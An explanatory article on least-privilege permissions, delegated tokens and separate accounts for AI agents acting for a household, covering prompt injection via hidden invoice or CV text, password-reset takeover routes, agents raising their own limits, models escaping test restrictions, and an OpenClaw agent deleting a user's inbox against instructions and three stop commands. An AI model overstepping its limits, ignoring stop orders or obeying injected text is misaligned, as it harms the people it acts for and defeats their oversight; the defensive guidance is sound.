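# Least-privilege permissions and separate accounts for AI agents that act for a person

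## Borrowed logins, delegated access and separate accounts

An AI agent is software, built on a language model, that chooses and carries out actions on other computer systems to pursue a goal someone has given it. A chatbot can explain an electricity bill, but an agent can also sign in to the supplier's website, check the meter reading, pay, and file the receipt. An agent's operator is the person or organisation that it acts for and that grants its access, and its provider is the company that makes or runs it. A tool is any function that the model can call, such as one that sends a message or queries a database. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

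Banks and mail hosts need to know who is making a request before they move money or open a mailbox. The caller presents a credential, which may be a password, a key, a card number, or a token that a system issues for a set purpose and usually a set time. Ordinary programs need credentials too, but they use them more predictably than agents do. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, points out that a click on a button is a clear, recordable sign of what a user wants, whereas an agent may receive a scanned invoice with a voice command and have to infer the extent of its authority from them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that the user typically states only a goal. The agent chooses the operations, and two ways of reaching the same goal may involve different data and have different effects on the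 outside world.

In this invented example, a household uses an agent to sort and pay its bills and book the family's travel. The agent's operator has $18,000 in a current account, a card with a $10,000 limit, and one main inbox that receives email from the bank, the airline, the school and nearly every website where the operator has a password. The operator has not yet decided how to give the agent access to any of these.

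### Three ways to give access

The quickest way to give an agent access is a borrowed login. The operator gives the agent a password, or a browser window that is already signed in, and the agent can then do whatever the operator could do on that site. Much of the appeal is that this works wherever a person can log in, including on sites that offer programs no other means of access. The agent's actions appear to the site as the operator's own. South describes this as a common practice that needs fixing, because services often log an agent's request exactly as they would log the user's, which leaves "a black hole for accountability" when someone later asks who did what. Agents that operate a web page visually, as a person does, also bypass the controls that services built for programs.

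With delegated access, the agent still enters the operator's account but with its own credential, usually a token. The token's scope (the list of actions and resources it permits) might include reading messages but not sending them. South wants delegated access to replace impersonation. The agent would prove what it may do and remain distinguishable from the person it represents, so the service could record both names. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a more detailed token that specifies the human, the task, the permitted tools, the destinations to which data may go, a budget and an expiry. An operator can delegate in this way only if the service, such as an airline, issues these tokens.

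A separate account is in the agent's own name and has its own contents and limits. It might be a mailbox to which the operator forwards bills, or a bank account that the operator tops up. Delegated access limits what the agent may do with the operator's own mail or money, while a separate account limits what mail or money is there at all. An agent using the mailbox for bills can't read letters from the operator's doctor there, because nobody sent them to that address.

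Applied to email, the differences come out as follows.

| | Borrowed login | Delegated access | Separate account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can do | Everything the operator can, including changing the account's settings | What the scope lists, in the operator's own mailbox | Whatever the new account allows, with only the mail that reaches it |
| What the other side sees | The operator | The mail host can see an agent acting for the operator; correspondents may see only the operator's address | The agent's own name and address |
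| What the operator can withdraw | The shared password, which the operator's own devices also use | The agent's token, with the operator's login untouched | The agent's whole account, with the operator's login untouched |

The last row matters most when something has already gone wrong. An operator who suspects a borrowed login has to change the password, sign out every device and sign back in, just when a working inbox is most useful. Revocation, the withdrawal of a credential before it expires, is simpler when only the agent uses the credential. South argues that revocation is not enough for a compromised agent, and that the organisation should delete the agent's identity from every connected system. The organisation can do this only if the agent has its own identity.

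These arrangements can be combined. For example, an agent with its own mailbox may also hold a read-only token for the operator's calendar. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between one identity for the user, one for each agent, and a short-lived one for each task. In every case, the agent exercises someone else's rights. *Delegation Rights* (2026) calls agents "account-level proxies" that fill in forms and draft messages within the account holder's permission but acquire no right of their own to enter the platform.

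An agent can have its own identity and still hold broad permissions. Companies have long used service accounts, which belong to programs instead of people, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against treating agents the same way. Developers create credentials for these accounts, embed them in configuration files and give the accounts standing permissions that nobody reviews. An agent makes such an account riskier because it chooses its actions at runtime, based on inputs its developer never saw, and can pass work on to other agents.

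### Least privilege and the confused deputy

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protecting shared computers. One of them, least privilege, covers how much access to grant: every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit the damage a program can do by accident. Least privilege also helps investigators, who after a misuse need to examine only the programs that held the privilege in question. Another principle makes refusal the default, so that a designer has to justify each access a program gets instead of trying to think of every access to block. Saltzer and Schroeder offered all eight principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

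Their glossary defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and thus "the unit of accountability". An operator and an agent that share a login are a single principal. The system cannot tell them apart, so it cannot give the agent fewer permissions than the operator.

Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs of 1975. A backup program needs the same files every night, and its author can list them. An agent's plan, as Zhou and Zhang note, is often incomplete when the operator delegates the authority, and it may change as results come in, so nobody can list the exact permissions beforehand. It is still possible to set a rough upper bound. For example, the household agent doesn't need permission to change the operator's bank password in order to pay the gas bill.

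Limiting a program's permissions matters even when the program is well written and its user has no special rights. Hardy (1988) illustrates this in *The Confused Deputy* with what he calls a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code for the machine, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to files in its home directory so that it could record statistics on its own use, but the company's billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

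The compiler had permission to write to the billing file, so the user only had to supply the file's name, without stealing anything or having permission themselves. Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but users had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but other files there were also sensitive, and someone would have to amend the compiler each time a new one appeared. Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It drew some authority from the company and some from whoever ran it, and could not indicate which it was using for a given file. He favoured using capabilities, references that both identify a file and carry permission to write to it. The user would have had to provide one for the output file, and would have had none for the billing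 file.

An agent that reads mail is a deputy of this sort. It holds the operator's authority while it processes text from strangers, which may contain instructions. Prompt injection is text in a message, page or file that the agent reads and wrongly obeys as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve it. The household might receive an invoice with a sentence in white type asking that all future payments go to a new account number. Surapani and colleagues observe that the inbox is both something the agent has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

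David C's title draws a comparison with an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in a database. Developers can prevent that attack because a database engine can keep commands separate from data. A language model doesn't separate them, because it treats everything in its prompt as text from which to predict the next fragment. He therefore calls these models "inherently confusable" and thinks it very possible that there will never be a complete fix. He grants that some techniques, such as marking outside text as data, make an attack harder.

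If he is right, Hardy's remedy carries over only in part. Capabilities would still stop the agent from using a permission that nobody gave it. But they solved the compiler's problem because the compiler, once it could specify which authority to use, would specify the right one. A model that mistakes a hostile invoice for its instructions may pick the wrong permission from those it properly holds. David C reports a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that processes information from some party drops to that party's privileges. A stranger has no right to spend the operator's money, so on a strict reading the household agent could not pay a bill while it was reading one. Few operators would want an agent that restricted, and the rest must decide how much authority the agent keeps while it reads a stranger's text.

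### Exposure and where to put the limit

An agent's access can also harm the operator without any hostile text. The agent may make a mistake, such as paying $1,840 on a bill for $184.00. It may pursue a goal beyond its instructions, such as arranging an overdraft nobody asked for because it was told that no bill must ever be late. Or a thief may copy its credentials and use them without the agent. These three sources of harm and prompt injection can look identical to the bank. *AI Identity* (2026) describes a hijacked agent whose token is correctly signed and passes every cryptographic check while the agent carries out an adversary's instructions. Zhou and Zhang also point out that an agent can complete its task and still have exceeded the authority it received.

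An operator who cannot tell the causes apart in time needs a measure that does not depend on them. That measure is exposure, the most harm the agent could do with its access before someone stops it. The same idea appears across the security literature under other names. David C measures the impact of a prompt injection by the worst that could happen if the attacker were given the agent's tools directly. Zhou and Zhang want evaluators to count the unauthorised effects that "remain enabled" as well as the agent's observed actions. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre tells organisations to restrict scopes and permissions so that "the blast radius stays small".

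Exposure is the most harm an agent's access could allow, however unlikely that harm is. An agent with wide access may run for years without an incident and still have the same exposure. Attackers adapt to the defences they meet, so a good record under last year's attacks is weak evidence about next year's. This is a reason to measure exposure, though someone who cares about average losses could fairly call it too pessimistic a measure.

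An operator who wants an agent to spend no more than $500 a week can write that limit into the agent's instructions or have the bank enforce it on the account the agent uses. The bank applies the limit whatever the reason for the payment, so it refuses overspending caused by a misplaced decimal point, an injected instruction, a plan the agent made unasked, or a thief with a copied card number.

A written instruction to spend no more than $500 works only if the model follows it. The model may misread the instruction or lose track of the running total. A hostile invoice can contain text that conflicts with the instruction, and the model reads both in the same prompt. An agent focused on avoiding late fees may give the limit too little weight. The instruction also can't stop a thief who has the card number, because the thief can spend without using the model. *AI Identity* notes that one agent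 identity can run in hundreds of instances at once, so each could stay under $500 while the total went far over. A cap on the account applies to their combined spending.

The agent still needs instructions, because no bank setting will stop it from paying the wrong plumber $90 or writing a rude reply to the school. And a limit on the account holds only if the agent cannot lift it. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrate this with a user called O'Hara. To find out whether O'Hara could ever get at a file, one has to check whether he has access now, whether he can change the list of people who have access, and whether he can change who may change that list. The household's $500 weekly limit needs the same check. If the agent signs in to the bank as the operator, it can raise the limit on the settings page whenever the operator could.

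## Roles, scopes, tokens and logs in existing access control

A company that employs a payments clerk has much the same problem as the household. The clerk needs enough access to pay suppliers but mustn't be able to raise their own spending limit. Companies have handled this for decades through identity and access management, and they use the same tools for software as for staff. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that person or program is allowed what they request. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes early agent deployments as a return to habits that security staff have spent decades trying to end. For instance, people share passwords with agents or give them keys that stay valid for a long time.

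### Service accounts and roles

Administrators can give an agent a service account, like the one that runs a company's nightly backup, and then forget the account exists. To prevent this, Microsoft recommends in its July 2026 guidance for companies that every agent have a dedicated identity, a named owner responsible for approvals and incidents, and a written statement of what it may do and why. Microsoft advises against reusing an old service account or sharing one secret among several agents, because nobody can then tell which agent acted, and revoking access becomes slow and incomplete.

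At Bank of New York Mellon (BNY), an early example, AI agents had company logins and direct managers, according to a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Computer Weekly's *Digital workers at US bank to get their own email accounts*. PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots* reports that one agent looked for vulnerabilities in the bank's systems, wrote code to fix them, then asked a human manager for approval. Another validated payment instructions. Neither had broad access to company-wide information.

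Administrators usually set permissions for groups of accounts rather than for each account. In role-based access control, they attach permissions to a role, such as "accounts payable", and assign the role to people or programs. A company with 400 clerks in the same role maintains one list of permissions instead of 400, and a clerk who changes department gets a different role.

Staff roles usually follow jobs, so they tend to grant more access than anyone needs on a given day. This is tolerable with people, who work slowly and mostly stick to what they know. NIST warns that agents work much faster and may try several routes to a goal, some using tools or data that nobody expected. It says an agent with broad access could delete an entire dataset this way. Microsoft therefore wants companies to build agents' roles around small tasks, such as creating a draft ticket, rather than around teams.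 In the household, reading bills and paying them would be separate roles.

Narrow roles tend to widen. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves looking things up. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, nobody redesigns the role, and the agent ends up with more access than anyone intended. Microsoft recommends giving the agent a minimal permanent role and granting extra permissions only for the duration of a task. The agent keeps the same identity throughout, so its record stays in one place. The extra permissions need to expire automatically, because otherwise they become permanent in practice.

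Microsoft also wants companies to control which tools the model can call. An agent without a delete tool can't request a deletion, even if its role would allow one. The role still matters because someone who steals the agent's credential can call the service directly and bypass the tool list.

### One payment, step by step

Roles work well inside an organisation that controls both the agent and the files. But the household's agent has to deal with a bank, whose administrators don't know it exists. OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting software limited access to someone's account, was designed for cases like this. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) notes that OAuth is also the main way to authorise agents in the Model Context Protocol, a common method of connecting models to tools.

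Suppose that the household's bank supports OAuth and the agent has a gas bill of $184.00 to pay.

1. The operator consents. The agent sends the operator to a page on the bank's own site, which lists the permissions that the agent wants. The operator signs in there and agrees, so the agent never sees the password.
2. The bank issues a token. Its authorisation server, the system that hands out credentials, returns a one-time code, which the agent's software trades for an access token. The token contains a scope, an expiry time and the name of the service that should accept it. The bank signs the token cryptographically, so any later change to it will show.
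3. The agent calls the payment service. It sends an instruction to pay the gas supplier $184.00, with the token attached.
4. The payment service checks the token. It verifies the signature and expiry time, makes sure that the token is meant for this service, and compares the instruction with the scope. If the scope covers only reading balances, the service refuses the payment.
5. The bank logs the request, with the operator as the account holder and the agent as the party that acted.

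The first step protects the operator only if the agent can't carry it out. An agent that controls a browser where the operator is signed in to the bank could open the consent page and click "Allow" itself. The bank can guard against this by asking for something the agent doesn't have, such as a fingerprint on the operator's phone.

The last step requires a token that identifies both parties. In ordinary OAuth, the bank knows which registered application is calling, but thousands of households may use the same application. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020, can supply the missing name. The agent sends the authorisation server a token that represents the operator and another that represents the agent. If the server accepts them, it returns a new token that contains both identities. In simplified form, the household's token might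 look like this:

```
subject     the operator
actor       the household's billing agent
audience    the bank's payment service
scope       payments
expires     10:15
```

RFC 8693 distinguishes delegation, in which the token names both the operator and the agent, from impersonation, in which the service can't tell the agent from the operator. The standard allows both. If the agent sends only the operator's token, the server may return one that names only the operator, and the log will look the same as if the agent had used the operator's login. An operator or company that wants both names in the log has to check that the service uses delegation.

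An agent may also pass work to another agent, which then calls the bank. The token can list the earlier agents as a history, but under RFC 8693 the bank must ignore that history and base its access decision only on the current actor and the token's main contents. An agent can ask for a smaller scope at each exchange, though the standard leaves it to the server's policy whether the scope shrinks. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a newer specification, as one attempt to ensure that permissions narrow as one program hands work to another.

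### A broad scope beside a narrow one

The token above has a one-word scope, "payments", which would let the agent pay anyone any amount that the account and the bank's limits allow. According to NIST, concern about coarse scopes like this led to Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396), a 2023 addition to OAuth. The agent sends a structured description of what it wants to do instead of a single word. The description has a type, such as a payment, and fields that the service defines for that type, such as the payee and the amount. The bank can show these details to the operator on the consent page and later compare the payment with them.

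| | Scope of "payments" | Rich Authorization Request |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator approves | Payments from the current account | One payment of $184.00 to the gas supplier's account |
| The agent tries to pay the supplier $1,840 | The bank pays | The bank refuses |
| A hostile invoice leads the agent to pay a stranger | The bank pays | The bank refuses |
| The most a thief with the token could take | Up to the $18,000 in the account, unless the bank's own limits stop it | Nothing, since the money can only go to the gas supplier |

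The bank must mark the approval as used after the first payment, or the agent could pay the same bill twice. It must also have defined a payment type with the fields in the right-hand column, because RFC 9396 supplies a common format and leaves the contents to each service. An operator can choose only among the permissions that a service offers, so if the bank offers nothing narrower than "payments", the operator can't get a narrower token.

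A narrow request can also be wrong. If the agent copies a fraudster's account number from an invoice into its request, and the operator approves it without noticing, the bank will allow only the payment that the fraudster wanted. The operator can catch the mistake on the consent page, but an agent that asks permission too often trains its operator to click "allow" without reading. NIST compares this problem to attacks in which criminals repeatedly send someone login prompts until the person approves one.

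So the narrowest permission isn't always the safest. A household with six regular bills might be safer with one approval that names the six payees and sets a monthly maximum, if the bank has defined that type of approval. More than $184.00 would be at risk, but the operator would have read the list of payees.

### Expiry and revocation

Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. An API key, a fixed string that identifies a program to a service, has the same weakness and, according to NIST, usually has no scope. People leave tokens and keys in configuration files and logs, where other people or programs can find them.

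A short lifetime limits how long a stolen token is useful. If the household's token expires after ten minutes, a copy found in a log the next day no longer works. Software can still send hundreds of payments in ten minutes, so a short lifetime doesn't replace a limit on the amount.

An authorisation server often issues a refresh token, which the agent can exchange for new access tokens so that the operator doesn't have to return to the consent page every ten minutes. A refresh token may last for months, and a thief who copies it can often keep renewing access until someone revokes it. The agent's software therefore has to guard it more carefully than the short-lived access tokens.

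Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, another addition to OAuth, makes a copied token less useful by tying it to a cryptographic key that the agent keeps. The agent has to prove with each request that it holds the key, which a thief with only the token can't do. This doesn't protect against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent holds both the token and the key.

If the operator sees an odd payment and disconnects the agent on the bank's website, how soon the agent loses access depends on how the payment service checks tokens. Some services check each token with the authorisation server, so the token stops working at once. Others check only the token's signature and expiry time. This is faster because it doesn't require contacting the server, but it doesn't detect the revocation. The agent can't get new tokens, but the one it already has works until it expires. The delay may be acceptable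 if the token lasts ten minutes, but if it lasts ninety days, the operator may believe that the agent has no access when it still does.

Revoking access also doesn't reverse completed payments, and who bears the loss is a legal matter. Microsoft advises companies to practise the whole procedure before they need it, including disabling the agent, replacing its credentials and reversing common mistakes. It also asks for a shutdown mechanism that invalidates the agent's tokens as well as its account.

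The operator also depends on the security of whoever issues the tokens. NIST and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency have written guidelines on this for federal agencies and cloud providers, and NIST (2026) announced the final version on 15 September. They cover token lifetimes, revocation, logging and the protection of signing keys. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) describes one of the attacks that prompted the guidelines, in which foreign attackers used a stolen signing key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one agency. Account holders could not have prevented this by choosing narrower scopes, because the attackers were writing their own tokens.

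### What a log can establish

After an incident, an investigator wants to know what the agent did and under what authority. Microsoft lists the information that each log entry should contain:

- the agent's identity, and the user it acted for
- the role and scope in force
- the resource and the action
- the time
- a reference number that links the agent's tool call to the record in the system it called

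With these, an investigator could match the household agent's decision to pay the gas bill with the bank's record of a payment at 10:07. Microsoft considers a log that contains only the model's responses useless for an investigation, because a message such as "I have paid the gas bill" doesn't show which account the agent used or whether the payment went through.

Even a complete log does not record why a request was made. If a hijacked agent uses its valid token to pay a fraudster, the log accurately records a payment on the operator's behalf. According to Enterprise Security Tech's description of joint guidance from security agencies, compromised agents with excessive permissions can approve payments or alter contracts while looking legitimate in audit logs. The log still helps people find the payment and perhaps reverse it.

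Booth and colleagues propose addressing part of this problem by tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from and considering that origin in access decisions. Such a system might refuse a payment when the account number came from an unverified email, even though the agent's token allowed the payment. The payment service would then need reliable information from inside the agent's software, which it doesn't receive in the five steps above.

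All these tools also depend on the agent using the credential it was given. NIST warns that even a tightly restricted agent may gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or using a forgotten credential it finds. If the agent finds an employee's password in a configuration file and signs in with it, the system will apply the employee's permissions and log the employee's name.

### What NIST has proposed and published

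The proposal to track data comes from a draft concept paper that Booth and colleagues published in February 2026. It describes a possible project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The project would examine how to identify agents separately from people, authorise them, link them to the users they act for and log their actions. The standards under consideration include OAuth; SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities; and SCIM, which can create and remove accounts across many systems.

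The paper is mainly a request for advice. Booth and colleagues ask, among other things, how to establish least privilege for an agent when its actions aren't fully predictable. They also ask how to judge the sensitivity of information an agent has combined from several sources, each of which the user may be entitled to see. They limit the first stage to companies and agencies, where administrators have more control, and leave individuals' own agents for possible later work.

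The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. A majority of respondents favoured adapting existing standards over replacing them, according to a conference talk by Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, reported in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. A separate NIST inquiry into agent security had a similar result. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) lists Okta, Cloudflare and Ericsson among those who favoured verifiable agent identities, scoped authorisation and very fast revocation. Some of these companies sell identity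 and access products, which weakens their agreement as evidence.

According to the project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST has since published a summary of the comments and a resource hub, and it now accepts feedback continuously. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to write in place of "AI".) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on 27 October, is the most specific result so far. It sets out ten principles, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. People should be involved when the stakes rise. The system should separate what an agent may do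 from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

A $500 limit enforced by the household's bank is a simple example of that separation. NIST wants delegation, least privilege, separate policies and predictable access decisions to work together against the confused deputy problem, and doesn't claim that any one principle solves it. It accepts that current standards and products don't meet all ten principles. The project plans demonstrations for both companies and consumers, a wider scope than it had in February. The guide to building such a system hasn't been published yet.

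### How US banks restrict their own agents

Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) reported on 23 November that several large and mid-sized US banks are tightening these controls on the agents they run internally. The banks were reacting to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped the restrictions on a test and got into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and elsewhere. According to Reuters' sources, the banks are bringing agents into their existing identity and access programmes, restricting the agents' credentials and separating test environments from the systems that run daily business. One source said banks also limit how long an agent can keep working.

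The full Reuters text, which Hindustan Times ran as *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, describes how banks are preparing for these limits to fail. Four sources said that banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using an employee's credentials. Banks are also reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect an agent from other systems and identify any processes it had created. They are separating activity records more firmly from agents so that an agent can't alter the evidence of its own actions. Because an agent may be doing necessary work when it is disconnected, some banks are testing backup procedures for functions such as loan processing and fraud detection, according to one source.

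The sources are anonymous, and several of the details come from only one of them. Reuters gives no figures on whether the controls have prevented harm, and says that no bank has so far been affected by an incident of this kind. The report is therefore good evidence of what worried banks are doing, but little evidence of how well it works. One source concluded that written instructions alone may not stop an agent from taking unwanted actions.

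### Access control without an administrator

Microsoft's suggestions for a company's first 30 to 90 days include listing every agent identity, removing broad roles and setting up monitored logs. Under the NIST guidelines on tokens, a cloud provider's customers are responsible for configuring its services and reviewing permissions. A bank can assign staff to this work, but in a household it all falls to the operator, who uses an agent partly to reduce administration.

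A company can register its agents with its own systems, but a household depends on its bank, airline and school, which each decide separately whether to recognise agents at all. Reuters reports that US banks have been blocking outside agents from customers' accounts, so the bank in the example may refuse to issue any token. NIST regards consumer agents as the harder case, because a business has little or no control over a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of looking at agent credentials that would link to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also easy.

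Many people install an agent on their laptop and run it under their normal user account. The agent can then open whatever they can open, which may include saved passwords and signed-in browser windows. A token for one $184.00 payment is little protection if the agent can also reach the bank through the operator's browser. NIST suggests running local agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that contains only the files and programs the agent needs. A separate user account on the laptop is a simpler barrier that a household can set up without an administrator or the bank's cooperation.

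## An email account for the agent

Most of the household agent's work arrives by email, including gas bills, airline confirmations and school letters about trips. Sharing the operator's main inbox is the quickest way to give the agent these emails, but it is also the most dangerous account to hand over, because it gives access to much more than bills.

The operator's own email account holds years of private history, such as doctors' letters and passport scans, none of which the agent needs in order to pay for gas. Anyone who can send from it can write in the operator's name to people who trust the address. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, found hundreds of installations of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, with control pages open to the internet (Krebs on Security, 2026). He warned that an outsider could read the agent's stored credentials there and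 impersonate the operator to their contacts.

The main inbox can also be used to recover other accounts, because most websites let customers reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. For this reason, Rishi Bhargava puts email first among the things to be careful about giving an agent, in an interview for Tom's Guide's *3 accounts you should think twice about letting an AI agent access*. He co-founded Descope, an identity-security company, so he has a commercial interest in the warning, but anyone can check that password resets work this way.

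### One password reset

Suppose the household's airline account stores the operator's card. The agent can read the main inbox and use a browser, but nobody has given it the airline password.

1. The agent opens the airline's sign-in page, clicks "Forgot password?" and enters the operator's email address.
2. The airline emails a link to that address. Such links usually work once and expire soon afterwards.
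3. The agent reads the message and opens the link.
4. The agent chooses a new password. The airline now accepts the agent as the operator, and the operator's own password stops working.
5. The airline emails a notice that the password has changed. If the agent can delete mail, it can remove the notice and the reset message.

Only the third step requires access to the inbox, and read access is enough. A thief could do the rest from another computer if a prompt injection got the agent to pass on the reset link. Even without any hostile text, an agent told to change a flight may reach a sign-in page and treat a password reset as the next step.

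A site that also requires a fingerprint on the operator's phone would block the agent at step 4. But the operator has to switch this on at each site that offers it, and it doesn't help if the site sends its second code by email too.

### Four set-ups

Gmail and Outlook both offer delegated access with named permissions. The table compares a separate mailbox that receives only forwarded messages with three ways of giving an agent access to the main inbox.

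| | Full access | Read-only | Draft but not send | Separate mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail permission | The full-mailbox scope | `gmail.readonly` | None exists | Any, on the agent's own account |
| Outlook permission | `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` | `Mail.Read` | `Mail.ReadWrite` | Any, on the agent's own account |
| What it can read | Everything | Everything | Everything | Forwarded mail, and mail sent to its own address |
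| What it can send | Anything, as the operator | Nothing | Nothing until the operator sends the draft | Anything, as itself |
| What it can delete | Everything | Nothing | Everything | Its own copies |
| Which passwords it can reset | Those of most accounts that use the operator's address | The same | The same | Those of accounts that use the agent's address, plus any whose reset messages reach it |

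Google describes the full-mailbox scope, whose official name is Gmail's web address, as permission to read, compose, send and permanently delete all mail. Google tells developers to request it only if their program must delete messages without going through the trash, because `gmail.modify` covers nearly everything else. Software often requests the full scope anyway. The January version of gogcli (2026), a free command-line tool for Google accounts, requested it by default. Agents that connect through IMAP, the protocol many mail programs use, also need the full scope, according to Google's *Restricted Scopes*.

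By default, gogcli also requested `gmail.settings.basic`, which lets a program create filters. A filter keeps working after the operator revokes the token used to create it. If the agent, or someone misusing it, creates a filter that archives every warning from the bank, the operator has to find and remove that filter separately.

Read-only access stops the agent from sending or deleting anything, but the agent can still read password-reset emails, and no Gmail scope limits reading to particular senders. The narrower `gmail.metadata` scope shows headers and labels but not message bodies, so the agent can't see a reset link. It could still see a code that a site puts in the subject line.

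Some software makes read-only access hard to arrange. One example is n8n, a tool that links online services. In the n8n forum thread *How to set Gmail OAuth for ONLY READ?*, a user reports getting an error unless they grant every permission. Another explains that n8n's built-in Gmail connection automatically adds `gmail.modify` and `gmail.compose` to the request. Setting up a custom connection avoids this.

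On Outlook, an agent can be allowed to draft emails but not send them. *Outlook Semantic MCP*, the documentation for Unique's mail connector, explains that the software requests `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, so a person has to send each draft from Outlook. But Microsoft bundles drafting with deletion, so the agent may still be able to delete everything in the inbox. The description of a closely related permission, *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, covers creating, reading, updating and deleting mail, and excludes only sending.

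Gmail has no equivalent, because `gmail.compose` covers both managing drafts and sending them. An operator can get a similar result by restricting the agent's tools. gogcli now has a `--gmail-no-send` option and rules that allow or forbid particular commands. Like the tool lists that Microsoft recommends, these limits don't apply to anyone who uses the token without the tool.

People disagree about whether to rely on narrow authorisation or on command rules. Instructions for agents that use gogcli, republished by SkillsMP, advise keeping broad authorisation in most cases and enforcing safety when the agent runs a command. Command rules can forbid actions that Google's scopes can't separate from others, but an agent that writes its own commands might leave out the option that applies the rules. The stronger arrangement is to request the narrowest scope that Google offers and use command rules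 for whatever the scope can't express. gogcli has made this easier by adding narrower Gmail permissions, including one for sending only.

### Controls on a separate mailbox

A separate mailbox keeps most reset messages away from the agent. It also lets the operator set limits that would be a nuisance on a personal account. For example, a cap of ten messages a day might suit the household agent well.

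Nylas, which sells email services to software developers, offers agent mailboxes with several such limits. Its platform enforces a daily cap on sent messages, set at 200 in the documentation's example. It can also reject a message before it is sent if any recipient, including one in BCC, is at a blocked address or domain.

For the household, a recipient allowlist would be more useful than a blocklist, because the agent needs to write to perhaps a dozen addresses and nobody could list all those it should avoid. Nylas leaves both allowlists and hourly caps to the customer's own code. Hourly caps matter because an agent stuck in a loop could use up its daily allowance in minutes. Nylas supplies a sample program that refuses to send more than 50 messages an hour, and every outgoing message should pass through it.

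These checks work only if the agent can't bypass them. In Nylas's examples, the same API key authorises both sending mail and setting the daily cap. An agent with this key could skip the sample program and might be able to raise its own cap. The program that applies the limits should hold the key, and the agent should only be able to submit messages to that program.

Forwarding rules determine which emails reach the agent. According to a copy of Google's Gmail specification on Rust Digger, automatic forwarding works only to an address that the account has verified, and the original message can stay in the inbox. If it does, the operator still has the gas bill even if the agent deletes its copy. Forwarding everything would defeat the purpose of a separate account, because the agent would also receive password resets. The rule has to select messages by kind as well as by sender, because forwarding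 all mail from an airline would send the agent password reset links along with booking confirmations.

The operator can safely use their main inbox as the recovery address for the agent's mailbox. But if the main inbox uses the agent's mailbox for recovery, the agent may be able to reset the main inbox's password.

The operator can open the Nylas mailbox in an ordinary mail program to see what the agent has written. Nylas also records the result each time it applies a rule to a message. A household without a developer could set up a second ordinary mailbox, which would keep the agent's mail separate but might not offer these caps and lists.

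A separate email account gives the agent less context and needs some upkeep. The agent can't look up a booking from two years ago unless someone forwards it. A supplier may refuse to discuss the person's account if the request comes from an address it doesn't recognise. If the gas company changes the wording of its bills, the forwarding rule may miss one, leaving it unpaid.

### The deleted inbox at Meta

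In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through an inbox. She told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent began moving messages to the trash. A comment in one of its commands described a "nuclear option" for everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list.

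Yue was following this on her phone. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked the agent what it was doing, then told it three times to stop, but it continued. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she ran to the Mac mini where it was working and killed its processes, and that the inbox was her personal one. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

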